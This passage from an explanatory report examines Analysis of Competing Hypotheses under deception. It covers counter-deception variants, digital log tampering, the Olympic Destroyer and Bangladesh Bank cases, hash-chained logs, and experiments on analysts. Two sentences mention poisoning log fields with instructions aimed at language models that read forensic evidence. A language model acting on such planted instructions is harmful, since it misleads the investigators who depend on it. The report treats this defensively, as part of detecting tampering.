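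This criticism is a little unfair to Heuer. His numerical version includes the false-positive rate, as long as "no enrichment" is one of the columns, but the ordinary version doesn't require the analyst to consider that rate.

The disconfirmation rule gives some protection here. Krypton would get a +2 under "enrichment", which the inconsistency score ignores. The problem arises if an analyst who has never heard of pipeline testing also enters −2 under "no enrichment". A minus means that the evidence would be unlikely if the hypothesis were true, and the analyst can judge that only by considering what else could have produced the evidence. In the running example, the intruder is the other possible source of the approval.

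### ACH-CD

Stech and Elsässer's modified version, ACH-CD (for counter-deception), adds denial and deception to the possible courses of action. It also requires estimates of how probable each item of evidence is if a hypothesis is true and if it is false. One of their two programs generates courses of action automatically for tactical problems. For strategic questions, analysts supply the hypotheses and the program adds one called "Other". Estimating all the probabilities is the most time-consuming part.

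For each possible observation, the tactical program then takes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

L = log [P(E|H) / P(E|not H)]

If H is what the deceiver is really doing, the sign of L shows what the deceiver would want to do about the observation. With invented probabilities and logarithms to base 2, it looks like this:

| Observation | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | L | Deceiver's interest |
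|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | Hide it |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | None |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3 | Simulate it |

Unlike the inconsistency score, L gives an observation credit for supporting a hypothesis. It also applies when the analyst doesn't see something. If A doesn't appear, the ratio is 0.2 to 0.9 and L is about −2.2, so the absence is fairly strong evidence against H. But if a deceiver would hide A nine times out of ten, the chance of seeing it under H falls to 0.08, the ratio for its absence becomes 0.92 to 0.9, and L is almost zero. An analyst who forgets that the deceiver may hide things will count the missing record against the true hypothesis, even if the arithmetic is correct.

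Analysts can use the list to decide where to look, but Stech and Elsässer point out that a deception planner can use it too. The list is therefore most useful to the analyst when it points to records that the deceiver can't reach.

They also distinguish coordinated deception from local faults. A photograph may be missing because of fog or an enemy smokescreen, and a false report may come from a double agent or from an ordinary agent who wants more money. Because a single item can't show which explanation is right, they look for a consistent pattern across many observations. Local faults are unlikely to produce such a pattern, but two altered records may be too few to reveal one.

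### Midway in hindsight

Stech and Elsässer illustrated their method with the Battle of Midway in June 1942, in which American aircraft carriers ambushed a Japanese fleet and sank four of its carriers. The Americans had learned over 90 percent of the Japanese plan through codebreaking and analysis. They used false radio traffic to suggest that their carriers were still in the southwest Pacific.

Japanese planners had considered three possibilities in their exercises before the battle. The American fleet might be surprised and come to retake Midway, it might be surprised and stay away, or it might be waiting for them. The planners had discussed all three but had never compared them against all the evidence at once, which is the main thing ACH tells analysts to do. Stech and Elsässer did the comparison for them and counted the items for and against each possibility:

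| Count of items | Surprised, responds | Surprised, stays away | Lying in wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACH: in favour | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| ACH: opposed | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| ACH-CD: in favour | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| ACH-CD: opposed | 9 | 8 | 7 |

They concluded that with either method the Japanese would have had good reason to re-examine their plan, which assumed that the Americans would be surprised and respond. But when only the items against each hypothesis are counted, ordinary ACH ranks the hypothesis that the Americans would stay away first, with six items against it, and the true hypothesis second, with seven. ACH-CD ranks the true hypothesis first. Each gap is a single item, so this is weak evidence for either method, but it shows that a small change in the evidence can alter a ranking by contradictions.

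Stech and Elsässer then put the evidence into a Bayesian network, a model that links events and observations by probabilities. They gave the ambush a starting probability of 9 percent and the Japanese assumption 70 percent. Adding only the signs of possible deception raised the ambush to over 85 percent and lowered the Japanese assumption to about 14 percent. With all the evidence up to 3 June, the ambush reached 98 percent.

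These figures don't test whether ACH-CD detects deception. Stech and Elsässer knew how the battle ended when they chose the evidence and the probabilities that connected it to the hypotheses. They acknowledged that the 85 percent figure only shows the effect of singling out the most suspicious evidence. They also studied only one battle, which did involve deception, so the case can't show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

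One of Stech and Elsässer's suggestions, experimenting on the opponent, doesn't depend on those probabilities. The analyst makes the opponent react and so gets evidence that the opponent hadn't prepared. For example, a realistic Japanese feint in the Coral Sea in late May might have revealed that the American carriers were no longer nearby, whatever the radio traffic suggested. Stech and Elsässer took the idea of such experiments from R. V. Jones, who wrote about unmasking spoofs.

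### Weak evidence and the most contradicted hypothesis

Pope and colleagues agreed with Stech and Elsässer about false positives and added two objections, one of them to deleting weak evidence. Judging diagnosticity consistently across every item and hypothesis is so demanding that analysts may give very coarse ratings. An item that distinguishes slightly between the hypotheses can then look as though it doesn't distinguish between them at all, and the analyst would delete it under step 4. Yet weak items can expose a deception, especially when an adversary would find them hard to fake or suppress.

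Deleting weak items can have a large effect. Suppose one planted record makes the benign hypothesis look ten times as likely relative to intrusion. Six independent weak items, each 1.5 times as likely under intrusion, together favor intrusion by a factor of about 11, enough to outweigh the planted record. Heuer told analysts to save deleted items in a separate list, so they aren't lost, but items on that list don't affect the ranking.

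Pope and colleagues also object to the disconfirmation rule. They think that trying to refute hypotheses suits science but isn't enough for intelligence work, where people may act in ways that look irrational to outsiders and evidence may come from untrustworthy sources. The most likely hypothesis may therefore have the most evidence against it, the most evidence for it, or neither. They say this is easy to show but don't work through an example.

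Counting contradictions can mislead even without deception. Suppose four independent items count weakly against one hypothesis, each multiplying its odds by 0.8, while a single item multiplies a rival's odds by 0.1. The first hypothesis keeps 41 percent of its original odds despite four contradictions, while the rival keeps only 10 percent after one. Heuer warned that a count of minuses ignores how strong they are, and weights or finer ratings can fix this.

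Finer ratings don't help when an opponent has fabricated the contradictory evidence. A convincing forgery looks like strong evidence, so a careful analyst who doesn't suspect it will give it a large negative score against the hypothesis it contradicts.

### Subjective logic

Pope and colleagues' alternative, ACH-SL, uses subjective logic, a form of probability that keeps "I don't know" separate from "probably not". An opinion about a statement has a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1. It also has a base rate a, the probability to assume when there is no information. The expected probability is

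E = b + a × u

In one of their examples, a "usually reliable" source reports that something is "likely". They use a table to convert the source's reliability into a belief of 0.8, and the report into a belief of 0.6 and a disbelief of 0.4. Discounting the report by the source's reliability gives a belief of 0.48, a disbelief of 0.32 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Doubt about the source thus becomes uncertainty instead of counting as evidence that the report is false.

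Two other sources are "fairly reliable" but report the same thing as "almost certainly true", so each contributes a belief of 0.57, a disbelief of 0.03 and an uncertainty of 0.4. Combining all three opinions gives a belief of 0.66, a disbelief of 0.22 and an uncertainty of 0.12. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability is 0.72. The uncertainty falls because the analyst now has three sources, but that drop is justified only if the sources are independent. If all three had copied the same forged register, the analyst would become more confident for no good reason. Pope and colleagues warn about such hidden common sources.

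ACH-SL also accounts for missing evidence by having analysts list relevant items they can't observe and give them an uncertainty of 1. An investigator who thought the transfer log might be incomplete could enter the transfer as unknown, whereas an ordinary matrix might include a row saying that no data left the network.

Analysts supply the probabilities that connect each item to each hypothesis. Software works out what each item alone implies about each hypothesis, then combines these partial results into one opinion per hypothesis. Several measures help the analyst look for trouble:

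- *Consistency* is 1 if all the items point the same way on a hypothesis, and falls towards 0 as strong items for and against it pull apart.
- *Concordance* is how closely two or more opinions agree, for instance what one item implies about a hypothesis and the overall opinion of it.
- *Sensitivity* is how much the result could change if one item changed.

Low consistency, together with low concordance for one or more items, could mean deception or a mistake. The analyst should then check how much the result depends on the discordant items, because one may be unreliable. If several hypotheses have low consistency, the list of hypotheses may be inadequate.

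In the running example, the approval would probably stand out because it points away from intrusion, while the archive and the missing or restored transfer record point towards it. But a genuine approval in an innocent case could stand out in the same way, and an intruder who planted enough false records could make the archive stand out instead. The measures are therefore better for choosing which records to check than for deciding which are false.

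Pope and colleagues say that ACH-SL isn't a complete solution to deception, and that researchers still need to work out how likely different kinds of deception are and how an adversary's strategic goals affect that likelihood. They only sketched the system for tracking source reliability over time, and they wanted a version simple enough not to overload analysts. The calculations are generally too complex to do by hand.

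### Counter-deception in computer security

Heckman and Stech (2015), in *Cyber Counterdeception*, applied this work to computer networks and treated the ability to test competing hypotheses as a requirement for detecting deception. They relied heavily on Barton Whaley, a scholar of military deception, who held that every deception creates at least two clues, one because the deceiver fails to hide every trace of the real thing and another because the fake fails to reproduce all of its features. An analyst using Whaley's method spots something incongruous, forms a hypothesis to explain it, tests the hypothesis and compares it with the alternatives, then repeats the cycle as new incongruities appear. Defenders need a detailed picture of a network's normal activity to spot these incongruities.

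Whaley was optimistic about clues, yet in his own history of deception the deceiver almost always succeeded, however sophisticated the victim. Heckman and Stech also acknowledge a dissenter, Scot Macdonald, who thinks new tools and channels generally favour the deceiver. They found no earlier scholarly research specifically on cyber counter-deception, so their chapter is a proposal built on ideas from other fields.

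Porter, a former CIA officer then working at the security company FireEye, doubts in *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* (2016) that Whaley's rule holds on networks. He argues that Whaley's evidence came from magicians and battlefields, where physical limits make faking difficult. An army has to build an inflatable decoy aircraft, but the digital equivalent takes only keystrokes. Intruders commonly delete or alter the logs that recorded them, and investigators have to interpret what is left. A deleted file, for example, cannot be classified as legitimate or malicious without context.

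Porter recommends looking at the size of the organisation behind an operation, which is harder to disguise. He suggests asking how much organisation the operation needed, how many people it would take to run it in secret at that pace, and whether the attacker or the victim had better access to technology. His example is APT29, a hacking group he describes as Russian-backed. It broke in with emails that could pass for ordinary spam and used techniques available to individual hackers. But the pace of its operations, its quick recovery after defenders removed it, and its careful choice of targets pointed to a much larger organisation.

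Porter suggests using these questions within ACH to eliminate improbable cover stories. In a matrix, the pace of APT29's work would count strongly against "a lone criminal did this", and the group couldn't remove that evidence just by editing a log. This is a good use of disconfirmation because the contradicting evidence is hard for the deceiver to control. But Porter designed the questions to identify who was behind a major operation, and they would help little in a case where one account copied files on one night. He adds that they may not provide definitive evidence even where they help.

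### Which criticisms apply to the rule itself?

An analyst who followed all of Heuer's advice, including the optional parts, would probably avoid the krypton mistake. Stech and Elsässer's criticism applies mainly to analysts who fill in cells without asking what else could have produced the evidence, and to the ordinary version of ACH, which makes that so easy to do.

Step 4 of Heuer's method includes deleting items with no apparent diagnostic value, so the weak-evidence objection applies to the method as he wrote it. But as the running example showed, keeping the weak items helps only if the analyst gives them small minuses or changes the score.

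Pope and colleagues object to the disconfirmation rule itself. Ranking hypotheses by the evidence against them makes sense if the contradictions depend on what happened. Once an opponent can create and remove contradictions, the ranking also depends on which records the opponent could reach, and an analyst can't separate the two effects from the ratings alone. Heuer allows analysts to overrule the matrix, but this helps only if something makes them suspicious.

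The objection is weaker for evidence that an opponent can't alter, so a contradiction in an independent record still has the force that Heuer gave it. In the running example, the investigator could count an outside provider's record of the transfer in full against the benign hypothesis, but leave out the approval's −2 score until the person named on it confirmed signing it.

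## How are digital records planted or erased, and how is tampering found out?

An investigator has to know who could have changed each record before deciding which contradictions deserve full weight. That depends mostly on where the record is stored and who supplied its contents.

### Which records can an intruder change?

Records on a machine the intruder controls are the least safe. Someone with administrator rights can usually delete or edit the machine's logs, the files those logs describe and the files' timestamps. In the running example, the archive is at risk, and so is the approval register if the stolen account can write to it.

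Even a log on a well-protected machine can contain text from outside, such as the user name typed at a failed login or the browser name a visitor's browser sends. The machine copies this text into the log whether or not it is true, so outsiders can put false statements there without breaking in. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Pandey and Bhujang, who poisoned such fields in an otherwise trusted operations log.

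Intruders have more trouble altering records that other machines hold. Some companies send each log entry to a separate server as soon as it is written, so editing the original later leaves the copy intact. Network equipment separately records which machines connected to which, and when. Banks, cloud providers and firms that rent out servers also keep records, and an intruder would have to break into each one to change them.

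### Three effects on a matrix

Breitinger and colleagues classify tampering by following evidence through an investigation. A suspect can destroy the evidence, hide it, or obstruct the investigator's tools, for example by giving them more data than they can process. If the evidence reaches the investigator, the suspect may have modified it, which includes fabricating a record or putting a genuine one in a misleading context. Their fifth category, injection, covers content that acts on the software reading the evidence, such as an instruction to a language model, though a false approval can mislead without one.

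For someone filling in an ACH matrix, these techniques have three possible effects:

| Effect on the matrix | Techniques | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| A row disappears | Destruction, hiding, obstruction | The transfer record, E3, is gone |
| A row appears | Fabrication | The register contains a false approval, E6 |
| A rating changes | Alteration, misleading context | E3 names a harmless destination |

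The constructed case used only the first two effects. For the third, suppose the intruder changes the destination in the transfer record to the company's own backup server. The transfer no longer contradicts the benign hypothesis, whose score falls from 4 to 2, just as it would if E3 had been erased. The investigator may also mark the transfer −1 under intrusion, because thieves don't usually send stolen files there. The margin then falls to 1, whereas erasing the record would have left it at 2. Altering a record can therefore do more damage than erasing it, and it leaves no noticeable gap.

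Misleading context can come from a genuine record. Breitinger and colleagues give the example of a real receipt planted to build a false alibi. Every word on the receipt is true, so checking whether it is genuine won't reveal the problem. In the running example, a real approval for a different job could mislead the investigator in the same way.

A better search may recover a missing record if the intruder hid it or buried it in other data. If the intruder destroyed it, the investigator needs another source.

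### The forged fingerprint in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer began wiping files on computers connected with the Games. It disrupted thousands of machines, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). Kaspersky, a security company that examined one of the affected servers, reports in *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* that the malware spread from machine to machine with stolen passwords and destroyed shared files for an hour. It then cleared the Windows event logs, deleted backups and restarted the computer.

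Researchers soon found resemblances to the work of several hacking groups. Cisco Talos, the threat research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, went through them:

- One file name resembled those in malware that the Lazarus group, widely believed to be North Korean, had used against Bangladesh's central bank. The routine for wiping large files was similar too.
- The malware shared 18.5 percent of its code with a password-stealing tool used by a group called APT3.
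- It contained a function for making encryption keys that researchers had seen only in the work of another group, APT10.
- It spread in much the same way as NotPetya, a destructive program from 2017.

Most of these clues were weaker than they looked. The APT3 tool was based on Mimikatz, a program anyone can download, and the details of the Lazarus malware were already public. Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory and that somebody had planted at least some of it.

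Kaspersky then found what looked like much better evidence in the program's Rich header, a little-known block of data that Microsoft's tools usually insert when they build a program. The header lists the tools and counts the components that went into the program, and Kaspersky's researchers sometimes use it as a fingerprint. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component matched Lazarus malware perfectly and matched no other file Kaspersky knew of, malicious or harmless. In a matrix with one column for each suspected group, this match would have contradicted every group except Lazarus, and evidence of that kind has the most influence under the disconfirmation rule.

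However, the header didn't match the program it was in. According to a second Kaspersky article, the header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming tools. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and its startup code was of a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The forged header was also completely different from the header of a program built in Visual Studio 2010 from nearly the same code, listing three C++ components instead of 14. It did match the Lazarus file that the attackers had copied it from.

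A second copy of the wiper, uploaded from France on the day of the attack, strengthened the case. It no longer waited an hour before shutting down the computer, and its header looked genuine. Its timestamp suggested that the attackers had built it after the attack began, so Kaspersky thought they had rushed and forgotten to fake the header. The timestamp is weaker evidence than the header mismatch because a program's author can also fake a timestamp.

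Kaspersky noticed the match with Lazarus on 13 February, four days after the attack, and thought it "too good to be true". Other details didn't fit. Lazarus protected its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas Olympic Destroyer used "123", and the sister of North Korea's leader was at the opening ceremony. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published on 14 February, also suggested the odd mixture of code might be a false flag. Kaspersky published the proof on 8 March, 27 days after the attack and about three weeks after it noticed the match.

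Exposing the forgery did not reveal who had made it. Within weeks, unnamed US officials told the Washington Post that Russian military spies were responsible, but Kaspersky pointed out that nobody could verify such claims. Public attribution came only in October 2020, when the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and said its hackers had tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese. The United States charged six GRU officers over this and other attacks, but no court has tested the charges.

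The false header misled people about who attacked the Games, but it could not have hidden the attack itself, because the malware was visibly destroying files. The case shows that capable intruders plant technical evidence and can make it look almost conclusive. It is much weaker evidence that they can make an intrusion look innocent. This forgery also failed, and forgeries that succeed completely can't be reported because nobody discovers them.

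### A theft that looked like a broken printer

Tampering made an innocent explanation seem more plausible in the 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. That February, thieves sent forged payment instructions from the bank to try to take $951 million from its account in New York, and they got away with $81 million. BAE Systems' *Two bytes to $951m* (2016) reports that the company's researchers found malware they believed was part of the operation and would have covered the thieves' tracks.

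The malware targeted the database where the bank logged its activity on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Fortune (2016) reported BAE's finding that the malware could delete records of outgoing transfers, intercept incoming confirmations and alter account balances. The bank also printed its confirmations automatically, which might have exposed the theft, but the malware overwrote the files waiting to be printed, according to SecurityWeek.

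On the morning of 5 February, Zubair Bin Huda, a joint director of the bank, found the printer tray empty and could not print the messages manually. "We thought it was a common problem just like any other day," he said in a complaint to the police (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2016). The printers had failed before. South China Morning Post's *Faulty printer and software led to theft of US$81 million from Bangladesh* reports that engineers could not fix them until 6 February, a day after the New York bank had sent queries about four transactions. Those queries contradicted the innocent explanation and were outside the thieves' control, but they went unanswered because of the printer fault. The bank took nearly four days to ask other banks to stop the payments.

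In a matrix comparing "theft" with "equipment fault", the deleted transfers and absent confirmations are missing rows. The altered balances change a rating, because a balance that should contradict "equipment fault" would now seem to fit it. This is the closest documented parallel to the running example, but it has no counterpart to the planted approval. The thieves didn't need a record showing that somebody had authorised the payments, because the staff already had their own innocent explanation.

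BAE inferred the malware's capabilities from its code, which doesn't show whether the altered balances deceived anyone. Huda gave his account of the printer in a police complaint after his bank had lost a large sum, so he had a reason to make the mistake sound natural. Neither Olympic Destroyer nor Bangladesh Bank involved a planted record that positively contradicted an intrusion, so that part of the reversal remains undocumented in these cases.

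### What tampering leaves behind

Erasing log entries may leave traces. Many logs number their entries, so if entry 4,118 is followed by 4,121, two are missing. Some systems write an entry at regular intervals even when nothing happens, so an hour without entries needs an explanation. Windows records an event when somebody clears its security log. These traces don't show what the missing entries contained, but an investigator who finds one can't treat the log as complete.

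Timestamps may also conflict. Suppose the approval register lists a manager's approval of the job at 9 p.m., but its database shows the entry arriving at 2:40 a.m., when the copying was already under way. Either one of the clocks is wrong or somebody backdated the approval. Some sequences are impossible whatever the clocks show, such as a program running before it has been fully written to disk.

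A forged record may also lack the other records that normally accompany it. A real approval usually comes with a request, an email notifying the engineer and a login by the manager who gave it. If an intruder creates only the approval, those other records will be missing. The header in Olympic Destroyer had a similar flaw, since it described parts that the program didn't contain. The attackers could change the header freely, but they could not easily make the rest of the program match it, because the program had to run.

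The most informative trace of tampering is usually a conflict with an independent record, which can go unnoticed until somebody compares the two. Breitinger and colleagues give the example of a photograph whose stored GPS coordinate doesn't match the place in the picture. The coordinate looks plausible on its own.

*HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes such comparisons when an intruder has wiped some of the logs. A language model suggests what the missing event might have been, and a separate rule-based program looks for a surviving record to confirm it. To confirm a suggested network connection, for example, the program needs a record with the same two addresses, port numbers and protocol, at nearly the same time. To confirm that a particular program ran, it needs a record that matches both the start time and the chain of programs that launched it,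 because a busy computer starts many programs at once.

If no record confirms a suggestion, the system can keep it as an unverified lead, but each such lead uses part of a limited budget. When the budget runs out, the system stops and reports insufficient evidence. Zhao and colleagues obtained their results assuming that at least one independent source had survived. That assumption is reasonable for testing a system, but in an actual investigation somebody has to establish it first.

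All of these traces can have innocent causes. Computers crash, clocks drift, and managers approve things over the phone without filing a request. The strength of a trace as evidence therefore depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the trace is with tampering divided by how probable it is without. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder's tampering leaves a gap in the log nine times out of ten. If the log also has a gap on three ordinary nights in ten, finding one multiplies the odds of tampering by only three. If ordinary gaps occur one night in a hundred, it multiplies them by 90. To interpret a gap, an investigator first needs to know how often the log fails on its own. Bangladesh Bank's printers were unreliable, so an empty tray was poor evidence of a theft, even on the day a theft caused it.

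### Why more independent records make forgery harder

The Olympic Destroyer malware cleared the event logs on the machines it attacked, but Kaspersky still reconstructed much of the attack. A hotel's network gateway had logged connections to a server in Argentina. Monitoring software on another computer showed that the attackers had entered on 6 February, three days before the destruction began. A Bulgarian company that had resold the Argentine server knew when the buyer had purchased it and which country's network he used to manage it. To hide all of this, the attackers would have had to tamper with records in several places.

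A simple model shows why that is difficult. Suppose each independent record has probability p of exposing a false story, either because the intruder couldn't reach it or because the intruder changed it badly. The probability that the story survives a comparison with n records is

S = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one half, the story survives one record half the time, three records 12.5 percent of the time and five records about 3 percent of the time.

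This argument fails if the records share a hidden source, a problem Pope and colleagues warned about. For example, if a dashboard, an automatic alert and a monthly report all draw on the same log, they count as one record, so n is 1.

Stolen administrator rights can have the same effect on records that really are separate. Let c be the probability that the intruder has one set of rights that opens every system involved. The story then survives with probability

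S = c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ

With c at 20 percent and p still at one half, five records leave the story a 22.5 percent chance of surviving. Ten records reduce that only to 20.1 percent, and adding more can never bring it below 20 percent. At that point, keeping one copy where the company's own administrators can't change it is much more useful than adding another log that they can change.

Records also expire. If network equipment keeps its logs for 30 days and nobody notices the intrusion for 90, the logs are gone without any tampering. *Cyber Counterdeception* points out that analysts can look for deception in cold cases, as people do with art forgeries, but this works only if somebody kept the material. An intruder who can wait may therefore have fewer records to erase.

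Finally, an independent record has to reach the investigator. New York sent queries to Bangladesh Bank during the theft, but they didn't help while the printer was down.

### What append-only logs can and cannot prove

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. If a computer sends each entry straight to such a log on another machine, an intruder who takes over the computer later can't rewrite what it has already sent. But the intruder may still be able to stop the computer from sending new entries or make it send false ones.

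Some logs also make changes detectable by means of a hash, a short string calculated from a piece of data. Even a tiny change to the data produces a different hash, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible. In a hash chain, the log calculates each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash and H is the function that calculates it. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and someone alters entry 400. Hash 400 changes, which changes hash 401, and so on up to hash 1,000. Anyone who saved the original hash 1,000 can recalculate the chain and see that the final hash no longer matches.

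However, someone must have saved that hash where the intruder couldn't reach it. An intruder who controls the whole log can alter entry 400 and recalculate every later hash, leaving a consistent chain. They could also cut off the last 50 entries, and the remaining 950 would still form a valid chain. Careful organisations therefore regularly send the latest hash to an outside party.

Even a perfect chain proves only that the entries have not changed since the log received them, not that they were true. Forensic examiners face the same limit when they seize a computer. They hash its contents to show that nobody has altered them since, but, as Breitinger and colleagues point out, the suspect controlled those contents until the seizure. If the intruder in the running example uses the stolen administrator's account to file an approval in the normal way, an append-only register will preserve the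 forgery. The register may even make matters worse if the investigator hears that it is tamper-proof and concludes that the approval must be genuine.

The register still records when the approval was filed and which account filed it. An intruder who forges the approval after copying the files can't insert it earlier in the sequence, even by backdating the form. But an intruder who files it the day before copying the files leaves an entry in the right place with a plausible date. The investigator then has to look for evidence of the forgery elsewhere, perhaps in a building log showing that the manager who supposedly approved the job had already gone home.

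## What do experiments show about people who use the method?

In the few controlled experiments on ACH, people who used the method were no more accurate than people who worked however they liked, and most ACH users didn't follow the disconfirmation rule. None of the experiments involved an opponent who had tampered with the evidence, but they show how people fill in a matrix and what they conclude from it, which affects how well the planted approval and the erased transfer would work.

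### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most detailed test involved 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Two papers report on this one experiment. Dhami and colleagues examined the analysts' written working, and Mandel and colleagues examined the probabilities they gave afterwards. The researchers randomly chose half of the analysts to receive a half-day of ACH training and then use the method. The other half received their training after the experiment and could approach the problem however they liked.

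The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. For example, 90 percent of the Conda were under 40, compared with 10 percent of the Bango. They also knew which characteristics the man had, and could assume that all of this was true. If the characteristics are independent of one another within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives a 46 percent probability that he is a Conda, 31 percent that he is a Dengo, 15 percent a Bango and 8 percent an Acanda.

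| What the analysts did | ACH group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of diagnosticity | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on key items | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
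| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

(Some totals are below 25 because not everyone's working could support the comparison.)

ACH made the analysts more thorough. They overlooked less evidence, and many more of them checked for linchpins. But they chose the correct tribe about as often as the comparison group, and nine of the analysts using ACH reached conclusions that didn't match their own matrices.

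Only one of the 25 applied the rating scale consistently to all the evidence and, as noted earlier, only five followed the disconfirmation rule.

ACH showed little sign of reducing confirmation bias, partly because there was little bias to reduce. Of the 20 comparison analysts who laid out the evidence in a table or list, 16 weighed evidence on both sides and four used only supporting evidence. One ACH analyst also used only supporting evidence, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. When the ACH analysts listed future events to watch for, they named 22 that would support their conclusion, 19 that would count against it and 27 that could do either.

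### Accuracy and coherence

Mandel and colleagues measured accuracy by the average gap between an analyst's probabilities and the correct ones. If y(h) is the analyst's probability for tribe h and x(h) is the correct one, the error is

MAE = ¼ × Σₕ |y(h) − x(h)|

The average error was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that ACH did harm and no evidence that it helped. Random probabilities would have given an average error of 0.33.

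ACH is meant to rank hypotheses rather than give exact probabilities, so its defenders could object to this measure. Mandel and colleagues also compared the analysts' rankings with the correct one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, the ACH group averaged 0.29 and the comparison group 0.24, which is no real difference.

Both groups gave incoherent probabilities. The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but their sum averaged 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the comparison group. The difference between the groups was not significant here either.

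Both groups did so badly that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between them. An analyst who answered 25 percent for every tribe would have had an error of 0.135, much lower than either group's average. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that the answers contained very little information about which tribes were more likely, which made any effect of ACH harder to detect.

ACH did help analysts judge which evidence was useful. Their usefulness ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, versus 0.17 in the comparison group. However, analysts with better ratings were more accurate about the tribe only in the comparison group. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working across the rows focuses analysts on the evidence, but that the scoring rule then gives them a poor way to combine it. They did not expect this result and want the test repeated. If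 it is replicated, an investigator using ACH might correctly identify the approval as the most important record and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Why ignoring support can mislead without any deception

The tribe problem shows how the inconsistency score can go wrong when all the evidence is true. Suppose an analyst gives a tribe −2 for each fact about the man that is true of only 10 percent of its members, −1 for each fact that is true of 25 percent, and no penalty for anything more common. With these invented rating rules and equal weights, the researchers' figures give the following scores:

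| Tribe | Population share | Inconsistency score | Probability from the 12 items alone | Probability with population shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 7 | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 7 | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 7 | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 7 | 15% | 31% |

All four tribes tie, although the correct answer is 46 percent for one and 8 percent for another. The real analysts' ratings varied, but 20 of the 25 who used ACH still gave at least two tribes the same rank, compared with three of the 16 comparison analysts who ranked all four.

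The score leaves out evidence that helps distinguish the two most likely tribes, Conda and Dengo. Ten of the 12 items cancel out between them. The other two, that the man wears traditional clothing and that he does not have fair skin, are each true of 60 percent of the Conda and 40 percent of the Dengo. Each item therefore multiplies the odds of Conda over Dengo by 1.5, and together they multiply the odds by 2.25. But neither item contradicts either tribe strongly enough to receive a penalty, so neither affects the score. A stricter analyst who gave −1 for 40 percent would rank Dengo last but leave the other three tribes tied.

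Counting support would not be enough to find the right answer either. The 12 items alone slightly favour Acanda, and Conda is more likely only because it has six times as many members. ACH has no step for taking group size into account, so the experiment partly tested whether analysts would do so anyway. The missing step is a fair criticism of ACH, but it means the poor results can't all be blamed on the disconfirmation rule.

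Mandel and colleagues also show that analysts who agree about the evidence can get different rankings. Suppose five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against hypothesis B. Hypothesis A scores 5 if each of its items gets −1. An analyst who gives −2 to all three items against B gets a score of 6 and ranks A first. One who gives −2 to only two of them gets a tie at 5, and one who gives −1 to all three gets 3 and ranks B first. (The paper has the first and last rankings the wrong way round, but its point still holds.)

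### Informants of uncertain reliability

Real investigators can't assume that all their evidence is true. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Christopher Karvetski and David Mandel tested ACH with sources of varying quality. They recruited 227 Canadian university graduates online and asked them to judge whether the suspect in each of six graffiti cases was a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check and two informants, graded on a scale used in NATO intelligence work. The best informants were "completely reliable" and made "completely credible" claims, while nobody could judge the reliability of the worst, whose claims were only "possibly true".

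The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment measured coherence instead of accuracy. Participants first said what probability they attached to each grade. The researchers put those figures into Bayes' theorem and compared the results with the participants' later judgments. About 65 percent of the time, participants picked the suspect type that their own figures favoured. There was no significant difference between those using ACH and those using no set method. Both groups' judgments also stayed too close to 50–50.

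The researchers also repeated each case with the two suspect types swapped, so a consistent person would have swapped their probabilities too. The average discrepancy was 0.22 with ACH and 0.18 without it, a small difference on the edge of statistical significance. ACH may have made people slightly less consistent, and the researchers found no sign that it made them more consistent.

The ACH participants discounted weak sources, but not enough. Evidence they had rated as no better than a coin toss still had about 30 percent of the influence of evidence they had rated as certain. At that rate, three worthless informants could roughly cancel one perfect informant. Karvetski and Mandel did not collect these ratings from the comparison group, so ACH may not be the reason participants discounted too little.

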